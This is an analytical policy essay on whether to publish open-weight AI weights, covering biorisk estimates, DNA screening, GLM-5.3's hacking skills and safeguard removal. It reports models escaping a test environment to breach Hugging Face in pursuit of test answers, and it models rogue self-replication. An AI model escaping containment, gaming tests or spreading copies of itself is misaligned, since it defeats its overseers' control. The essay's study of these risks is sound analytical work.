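Tamper-resistant training tries to make the model itself hard to retrain. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by copying the model, fine-tuning the copy on harmful material for k steps, and measuring how much it has learned. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the developer looks for weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

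U(w) − λ × H(w after k steps of attack)

U is the model's error on useful tasks, H is its error on harmful ones, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. The weakness is that a real attacker can use different data or many more than k steps.

Determined fine-tuning can still defeat both methods, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so at best the methods make an attack laborious. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove at present, but warns that prevention alone isn't enough once weights are public.

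Making an attack laborious also helps less than it might seem, because only one person has to do the work. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out in their framework that whoever removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with everyone else. Suppose 1,000 skilled groups work independently, and each has a 0.5% chance of removing a protection and posting the result. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. If better protection cut each group's chance to 0.01%, the overall chance would still be about 10%.

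These methods matured too late to explain the mixed positions of 2023 and 2024. Seger said in the 2024 interview that no available safeguard would make a dangerous model safe to publish. She mentioned the idea of weights that ruin a model's abilities when someone tampers with them, but noted that this would also prevent useful changes. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026) still called the removal of dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

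The 2025 results can help explain why safety researchers then started working on open models. They gave people who worried about releases something to do besides opposing them, but no good reason to think a dangerous model had become safe to publish.

### Opening a model in stages

Staged release applies the same compromise to policy. A developer first offers a model through a service it controls, learns how people use the model, and widens access in steps. Seger and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as an alternative to publishing weights, but by 2026 some developers saw it as a step towards publishing them.

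Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, makes two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before a release, it asks whether the model is safe even with its guardrails removed, and whether the outside world is ready for it. If defenders need more time, the company can offer the model through a monitored service, let customers fine-tune it on the company's computers, or give vetted defenders access. At each step, it aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model it holds back might become safer to publish later, for instance once defenders have patched their systems.

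Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether it would add risk beyond existing open models. The company ran its own tests and fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its most dangerous abilities. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Critics of restraint had asked for this kind of marginal-risk test, and safety organisations carried out part of it.

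The case for waiting rests on the fact that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, an asymmetry described in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100 units, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would cause harm worth 1,000. Publishing at once is worth 50 units on average. Suppose instead that the developer first spends three months on a monitored stage, which reduces the benefit by 10 units, and withholds the model if it finds danger. If the stage would expose 60% of dangerous models, this plan is worth about 67 units on average. If it would expose only 10%, the plan is worth about 45, and the developer would do better to publish immediately.

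A stage in which developers only monitor ordinary customers may reveal little, because someone planning an attack has good reason to wait for the weights. Deliberately fine-tuning the model for harm, as Thinking Machines did, should reveal more. The framework also calls for stricter warning levels for open models than for closed ones, since developers can't monitor or restrict an open model afterwards. Its assessment combines a model's abilities with who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could cope.

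Competition limits how long a developer can wait. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly, because AI advances so fast that what defenders learn soon goes out of date. *Beyond the Binary*, which CFG's researchers completed in July 2025, pointed out that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

People can support staged release without changing their minds about open weights. Someone who favours restraint may expect the most capable models to stay at an early stage for years, while someone who favours openness may expect nearly all of them to move past it within weeks. Their shared support for the procedure can therefore be mistaken for agreement about how dangerous open weights are.

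### New people in the debate

Newcomers alone could have softened the community's average opinion. Suppose 100 people worked on catastrophic risk from AI in 2023 and 70 of them favoured restraint. If 120 newcomers arrived and 36 of them favoured it, support for restraint would fall from 70% to 48%.

Nobody seems to have counted the real community this way, but the groups writing about open models have become more mixed. Four of Casper's co-authors were affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up only in 2023. Contributors to Bengio and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* include employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Meta, as well as Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. A document they all have to accept is unlikely to include a call for a ban on open weights, even if some of them privately favor one.

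Some of the same people also worked on several of these documents. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann were lead writers of the *Singapore Consensus* and co-authored *Open Technical Problems*. The third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, also worked on the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, and Casper gave feedback on it. All three documents favour managing the risks of open models, but they represent fewer independent judgements than their long lists of names suggest.

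Seger's interview is some of the earliest direct testimony that the debate had softened. She recalled that the debate was extremely polarised when she began her research about a year and a half earlier, and thought fear had led some people to reject openness before they had worked out the details. By mid-2024, she said, people at workshops got annoyed if anyone still called the debate polarised. *Open horizons*, a report from Demos and Mozilla, likewise describes an "us-v.-them standoff" giving way to collaborative conversations. The report drew on an expert workshop in June 2024, according to *Open Horizons*, an article by OpenMined, which took part.

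These accounts fit others' mixed statements from 2024, and they describe a change that came before both R1 and Trump's election. But workshops on compromise tend to attract people who are willing to compromise. If the firmest opponents of open weights stopped attending or were never invited, the mood would have improved even if nobody had been persuaded. Seger, at least, took part before and after the change, and she still thought there might one day be a model that nobody should publish.

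## Is the softer position justified for biological risk?

If any model should stay unpublished, one that helps amateurs make biological weapons is an obvious candidate. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. He still thinks they would probably do more good than harm. His reasoning holds only if open weights reduce the risk of AI takeover, and nobody has measured whether they do.

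### How Greenblatt reaches 100,000 deaths

In most years such models would kill few people or nobody, but they would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt takes COVID as his example, with about 30 million deaths, and thinks the models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll is

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

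This is less than a third of Greenblatt's figure of 100,000. To reach that figure, the annual chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt doesn't explain the difference, but he notes that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the average toll. If nine in ten pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million, and 0.1% a year would be nearly enough.

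He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. He also fears that a well-publicised early attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

The figure of 100,000 deaths is the difference between a world where people can download such models and one where nobody can and closed models have strong safeguards. It doesn't measure how much risk each new release adds.

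### What other estimates suggest

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) is the best check on Greenblatt's figure. He considered only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus. He estimated how many people could make one, how many of those would get past the police and other obstacles, and how many would try in a given year. He then multiplied by the chance that an attack kills at least 10,000 people and by the average death toll if it does.

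In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his estimates and gave their own. The table shows these results alongside those of two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Estimate | What AI can do | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
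|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open models significantly help amateurs | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | About 100,000 more |
| Righetti | Help with laboratory work and planning | From 0.15% to 1.0% | From 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | From 0.1% to 0.6% | From 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Righetti, deadlier scenario | The same, plus help finding new viruses | From 0.15% to 1.3% | From 2,000 to 52,000 |
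| Parry and colleagues | Five times as many novices succeed in the laboratory | From 0.3% to 0.7% | No estimate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | From 0.3% to 1.5% | No estimate |

Righetti expects AI to raise the chance of an epidemic by much more than Greenblatt does, but he expects an average epidemic to kill 2.5 million people rather than 30 million. Combining Righetti's increase in probability with a COVID-sized death toll would give about 255,000 expected deaths a year.

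Righetti's figure of 14,000 is also a median, while Greenblatt gives an average. Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and in a distribution this skewed, the average is well above the median. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore high but not unreasonable, especially since Righetti left out states and larger groups.

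The surveys cover a broader set of risks. Parry and colleagues asked about human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, that kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They asked forecasters to suppose that the 2025 laboratory trial was repeated and that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 roughly doubled. It rose to 1.3% if 50% succeeded instead. The forecasters evidently thought that obstacles outside the laboratory would offset much of any gain in skill.

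There is some reason to doubt the larger increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the 46 experts it surveyed expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Later that year, Parry and colleagues' forecasters still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The two panels were different, but the contrast suggests that people overestimate how much they will change their minds.

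It isn't clear whether any open model has reached Greenblatt's threshold. In mid-2025 he put the chance that o3 had reached it at perhaps 35%. That August, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that the company's open model, gpt-oss, did worse than o3 even after the company fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology. That is reassuring about the open models of 2025, but open models have since stayed only months behind the best closed ones, so the best of them have probably overtaken o3.

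### How much does the rarity of bioterrorists help?

A common reply is that almost nobody wants to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. A commenter under Greenblatt's post similarly argued that terrorists seldom use the many cheap ways to do great damage without biology.

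Greenblatt agreed that the small number of attackers reduces the risk a lot, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Righetti also allowed for the rarity of attackers. He assumed that only about 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to cause an epidemic each year, and noted that no terrorist has ever caused one. His low numbers already account for rarity, so it is a reason to accept them but not to lower them further.

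It matters more whether easier attacks would attract more attackers. Righetti modelled this for people with science or engineering degrees. When he raised only their assumed success rate in the laboratory, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their assumed willingness to try, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000.

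The evidence on willingness to use biological weapons is mixed. COVID does not seem to have made them more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, but public records miss many plots. The records list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, whereas some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to carry one out.

A few years without such an epidemic would be little evidence of who is right. The chance of five such years in a row is about 95% at Righetti's higher figure of 1% risk a year, and about 99% at his lower figure of 0.15%.

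### The break-even point

Suppose Greenblatt's cost is correct. As a share of about eight billion people, it is

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00125%

If open weights cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.00125 percentage points, or one in 80,000, they would prevent as many deaths on average as they cause in a year. Greenblatt thinks AI takeover and other causes will kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or 1.6 billion people. Open weights would need to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset the deaths they cause in a year.

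People who worry less about takeover need a larger reduction.

| Expected share of humanity killed by AI takeover | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0.006% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.125% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.25% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 12.5% |

The harm also recurs each year, because published weights stay available. If the danger lasted ten years before defences caught up, open weights would have to do ten times as much good as they would to offset a single year of harm. For someone with Greenblatt's fears, that would still be a tiny reduction in risk.

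Greenblatt thinks publishing these models would be harmful if it didn't reduce the risk of AI takeover. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model through a closed service, and he doubts that it would. His case for tolerating these models therefore holds only for people who are very worried about AI, and a legislator who thinks AI takeover is science fiction should be stricter than he is.

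### Open weights might raise the risk of takeover

Conversely, if open weights increased the chance of everyone dying by 0.00125 percentage points, they would cause 100,000 deaths in expectation, on top of those from bioterrorism. Restraint would then reduce both risks, so there would be no trade-off.

Because both possible effects are so much larger than the cost in biology, a slight change in confidence can reverse the answer. Suppose open weights either lower or raise the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If someone is 60% confident that they lower it, the expected benefit is

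(0.60 − 0.40) × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000 lives

which exceeds the cost. At 55% confidence, the benefit falls to 80,000 lives, and publishing does more harm than good.

Greenblatt credits open weights with benefits to safety research and public awareness, but concedes that they could also help outside researchers make AI more capable, and that a release might leak a company's best algorithms to its rivals. Commenters added that publication could give a state such as North Korea a model it couldn't have built, and that a surge of bioterrorism could make governments worse at handling AI, much as COVID seemed to make politics more reactive.

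He doesn't try to show that the good effects are larger, which he says depends on "tricky quantitative questions". The evidence on research doesn't support his view very well, since most outside safety work seems to use models far smaller than the ones likely to reach the biological threshold first. The research benefit of publishing the largest models might still exceed one part in 16,000. But because so little is known about effects in the other direction, his conclusion is a reasonable, informed guess that is too weak to justify a release by itself.

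### Accepting deaths for an uncertain gain

Greenblatt describes publishing such models as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit later. Many people would object to this trade even if they accepted every number, because the victims of an epidemic would not have agreed to it and the company releasing the model would profit. Greenblatt partly shares this objection and suggests that only an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, could properly approve such a release.

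Defenders can reply that the terrorist does the killing, and that governments accept statistical deaths whenever they permit a useful technology. They can also say that if withholding weights makes takeover more likely, the deaths a takeover would cause count too. These replies show that a predictable death toll doesn't by itself rule out a policy.

They are a weaker defense of this trade, because other policies might achieve the same gain with fewer deaths. A company could offer structured access to a closed model, or remove virology from an open model's training data, which Greenblatt guesses would cut the danger by a factor of two or three. A company that has tried neither has little basis for saying the deaths are necessary.

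The low break-even point is a reason for caution. By the same arithmetic, almost any act that killed 100,000 people would be worthwhile if it cut the expected deaths from AI takeover by one part in 16,000. Few people would accept that reasoning in other cases, particularly when nobody can check whether the reduction happened.

This objection applies more strongly to publishing a model than to declining to campaign against its release. Someone can think a release is wrong and still spend their time on a problem they are more likely to solve.

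### Are experts the greater danger?

Some critics of the laboratory trials expect AI to make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with this kind of work.

Righetti's central estimates allow a rough comparison. Multiplying them together gives each group's share of all attacks, before and after AI provides serious help.

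| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus | Would try each year, per million | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged | About 70%, falling to 20% |
| People with science or engineering degrees | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | About 20%, rising to 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | About 10%, rising to 20% |

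On these figures, the critics are right about the present, when trained biologists account for most of the risk. AI then doubles the number of attacks by biologists, while attacks by other science and engineering graduates rise about twentyfold because there are so many more of these graduates. Studies of experts would give earlier warning, but the larger increase in attacks would come when models can help people with an ordinary degree, which is the threshold Greenblatt chose.

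Experts could also do more harm per attack. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps find new viruses, the chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths almost quadruple. Greenblatt's tolerance of open weights covers only a limited range of models. He expects the danger to get much higher once models can significantly speed up weapons research, and thinks open weights would then be "more straightforwardly bad".

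Recent cases of suspected misuse also involved trained people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In its five biological cases, scientists used Claude for worrying research, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

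These cases show the value of monitoring, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Anthropic was unsure of the scientists' aims, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

### Can defence keep up?

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei explained why openness might favour attackers in biology. He worried that capable models might let people weaponise viruses quickly with materials that are easy to get, whereas defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example of such a defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID vaccines.

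Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's power to improve biological defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI may well shorten the design of a vaccine or a test, but it will do less to speed up building factories, running trials and vaccinating billions of people. Amodei is probably right about defences that start only after an attack. His claim about the attacker is less certain, since the 2025 trial found laboratory work very hard for beginners. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still holds attackers back, but less than it used to.

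If Amodei is right, a short delay in publishing a model would help less in biology than Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer suggests. A few months may be enough to patch software but is far too short to build a vaccine programme. A delay would help more if governments and companies had defences they could deploy within that time.

### What DNA screening could replace

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the quickest of those defences. Many biologists order DNA from manufacturers. Manufacturers that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the danger at his first threshold, but not once models can help design new weapons. Unlike a limit on weights, screening works whichever model an attacker uses, including Chinese models and models that people have already downloaded.

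Forecasters also expect a lot from screening. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if screening was mandatory, the most capable models had closed weights, and companies prevented users from getting around safeguards. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk in the forecast. Because they include closed weights and safeguards, the forecast doesn't show that screening alone would be enough.

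Screening has much broader support than limits on open weights. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces a June letter asking for legislation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy for federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Scientists who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

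The policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals, who can buy from suppliers that don't screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover them too. 王方 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that three American biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but saw gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and leaves older DNA-printing machines in use. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals.

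Other countries may follow. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

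People who worked on screening rather than opposing open-weight releases have therefore chosen well. But the White House policy came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect only in October 2027, and the gap for private buyers will last until Congress acts. An open model could cross Greenblatt's threshold before then, if none has already. A developer that finds its model is above the threshold has a good reason to withhold the weights until mandatory screening covers every buyer.

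## Is it justified for cyberattacks and loss of control?

Cyberattacks have no checkpoint like DNA orders, because a hacker doesn't have to buy materials from a supplier. But a company can repair software much faster than a government can vaccinate a population. People who tolerate open models with strong hacking skills are betting that defenders will fix flaws before attackers use them to do too much damage. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is the best test of that bet so far.

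### What GLM-5.3 can do

An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported similar skills in GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download.

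Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two models from earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never did.

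GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on these tests. But Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if people distrusted open ones, so other testers' results matter more than usual.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published an assessment 12 days before Anthropic did. It judged GLM-5.3 the best open model yet at hacking and, according to Blanco, put it about four months behind the American frontier. This fits Anthropic's finding, since Z.ai published the weights more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated the previous model about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't sell a closed model.

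Three other groups tested GLM-5.3. For the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated a somewhat longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing an attack once is a low standard, but an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

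Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group might have used them to achieve something similar. Seger and colleagues had asked developers to consider, before publishing a model, what others could turn it into, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve in only two months.

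### How well its safeguards held

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. People who run the model themselves can leave those systems out. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique. Fasano and colleagues reported that none of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards in place.

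The comparison with Claude is not quite like for like, because the technique that worked every time required altering GLM-5.3's weights, which Claude's users can't do. But that restriction is the advantage of a closed model. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to alter the weights. Other developers had published altered versions within days of the release, according to Blanco, and an attacker can download one for free.

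Blanco also notes, citing The Decoder, that the simulation did not run any code, so it measured how willing GLM-5.3 was to help and not whether an attack would have worked. Anthropic's exploit tests did measure technical skill, but against software in a test environment. Neither kind of test can show how many more successful crimes to expect.

### A quiet month

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but thought they would continue existing trends at a faster pace. He thought people warning about open models had made a prediction that could be proved wrong, and that the evidence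 so far was against them.

Lambert was right to ask for a testable prediction, but we can learn little from a month without reported attacks. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and criminals need time to learn a new tool. Investigators may never find out which model an attacker used.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is undecided between two possibilities: GLM-5.3 causes one serious attack a month on average, or it causes none. About 40 days pass, in which the first possibility would produce 1.3 attacks on average. If investigators publicly trace a share s of them to the model within that time, the chance of hearing about none is

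e^(−1.3 × s)

| Share of attacks quickly traced to the model | Chance of hearing about none, if the model is dangerous | Confidence that it is dangerous, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 47% |
| 50% | 52% | 34% |
| 90% | 31% | 24% |

If attacks are rarely traced to a particular model, the quiet month should hardly change anyone's mind. It does count against the most extreme forecasts, in which a leaked model would have crippled essential services within weeks, because people would have noticed the disruption even without knowing which model was responsible.

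### Black October

The quiet ended later in October, when companies and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), on 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open models. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert described strained emergency responders, critical flaws in widely used software and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He presented these as signs that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise, but did not attribute them to GLM-5.3.

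A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence because defenders may well have found them. Lambert also warned that cryptocurrency companies are a poor guide to AI's effects because hackers have robbed them for years. Even a real rise in attacks would not show whether open models were to blame, since attackers also use closed ones.

Blanco reports Lambert's observation that most of the known attacks involving AI have been publicly attributed to closed models, not open ones. This may reflect who keeps records more than which models attackers use. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs and publish what it finds, as Anthropic does, but nobody has such logs for a downloaded model. We would therefore expect closed models to account for most publicly known attacks even if criminals used both equally.

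By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his earlier argument, but he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected an expensive period in which the industry would have to change how it works with software, and he gave more credit to people in the AI safety community who had described this sensibly. His remaining confidence came partly from how much has to go right for an attack to succeed. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in Firefox that would let a website steal visitors' files, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

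Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives a reason to think the remaining steps will offer less protection. He argues that cybercrime mostly isn't held back by any one task, but that criminals could transform it by privately running AI agents that help with many tasks at once. An agent might break into a network, stay there and spread, with a person checking on it occasionally. If Saxe is right, counting exploits understates the danger. Irregular's three completed attacks out of 13 suggest that open models have begun to do this kind of work, though not reliably.

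The difficulty of tracing attacks is also a problem for Scott Alexander's plan, which relies on a damaging hack to turn governments against open weights. Voters and politicians will blame open models only if they learn that one was involved.

### The Hugging Face breach

Defenders have good reasons to want open models too. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, they used a flaw unknown to the software's makers to enter Hugging Face's live systems.

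Hugging Face then wanted to use AI to analyse the records of the attack. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) both reported that it used GLM-5.2. Records of an attack contain much of the same material as a request to carry one out, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes also block victims who are investigating an attack.

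Supporters of open weights can fairly use this case against the idea that closed models are safe and open ones dangerous. The case is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. Hugging Face needed a model that could read its records, and GLM-5.2 was good enough, even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking. A rule that delayed only the most capable models would still have left Hugging Face with a model it could use.

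Closed developers could also reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But registration suits large, established companies better than volunteers who maintain free software. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools as well.

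How long a developer waits before releasing a model's weights matters more than whether it waits at all. Suppose that once defenders have a fix for a flaw, they install it on half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. After two weeks, about 71% are still vulnerable, and after five months only 3% are. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave its chosen defenders well over four months before those weights came out. Defenders also need time to find the flaws and write the fixes, so two weeks leaves little time for anything beyond testing the model.

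Declining to campaign for a ban is easier to justify for hacking than for biology. Defenders can repair most of the damage and protect themselves against the next attack, and they get real help from open models. Safety groups should still speak up about how a developer releases a model that is well ahead of every other open one. A few months' delay, with early access for defenders, would address the main danger without taking away the models Hugging Face relied on. Safety groups in London or Washington have little influence over Z.ai, but they could ask American developers for such a delay.

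### Could a rogue model gain power by spreading?

Loss of control is a different risk because the attacker would be the model itself. The usual fear is rogue replication, in which a model copies its weights to other computers, keeps itself running and spreads faster than people can shut it down. If the developer has already published the weights, the model doesn't need to steal them first.

Richard Ngo doubted in 2024 that a model would gain much power this way, and worried more about AI systems inside influential institutions. One reason to agree is that a copy on a stolen computer has to find hardware and money while people hunt for it, and those people can get help from companies with better models and far more computing power. A system inside a large company or a government already has computing power, access to private information and people who act on its advice.

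Running a large model secretly is also difficult. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, while eWeek gives about 700 billion for its base model. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 320 to 700 gigabytes. Most hacked computers could not run a model that large, so a rogue copy would need servers that somebody pays for and probably watches.

Whether copies multiply depends on how quickly they spread and how long they last:

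R = new copies that each copy makes per month × months that a copy survives

If R, the average number of new copies each copy makes while it survives, is below 1, the copies die out. Suppose each copy makes 1.5 others a month and survives for two weeks. R is then about 0.75, and 100 copies fall to about six after ten generations. If each copy survives for a month instead, R is 1.5, and 100 copies become nearly 5,800 over the same number of generations. A modest improvement in hiding, or in hacking, which gives a model more places to run, could therefore turn a nuisance into a serious problem.

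Ngo wrote before open models could build exploits, and GLM-5.3 weakens his argument somewhat. The Hugging Face breach fits his view better. The models that escaped belonged to a leading company, which provided the computing power and tools they used. They were trying to get the answers to a test, not more hardware.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, plays down this kind of incident. He argues that recent failures at frontier companies happened because the companies had built faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them, and that following years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. His explanation is reassuring about closed models only if the companies start following the standards. It is less reassuring about open models, because thousands of people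 run them with their own precautions or none, and a reporting rule for companies would not cover most of those people.

### Have open models reached Greenblatt's thresholds?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt said he would oppose releasing a model once it could make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or replicate and adapt without human help.

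Algorithmic progress means finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. At 1.5 times the normal speed, researchers would make a year's progress in eight months. To reach that speed, AI would have to cut the total time a project takes by a third, which is harder than it sounds. If programming takes up 40% of a project and AI halves that time, but other work such as waiting for experiments takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 20% shorter, a speed-up of only 1.25. So a model could write most of a company's code without making progress 1.5 times as fast.

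Greenblatt thought Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research probably corresponds to a somewhat larger speed-up than his. He added that the speed-up depends on which skills a model has and how much a shortage of computing power slows research. His measure therefore doesn't correspond exactly to a test score.

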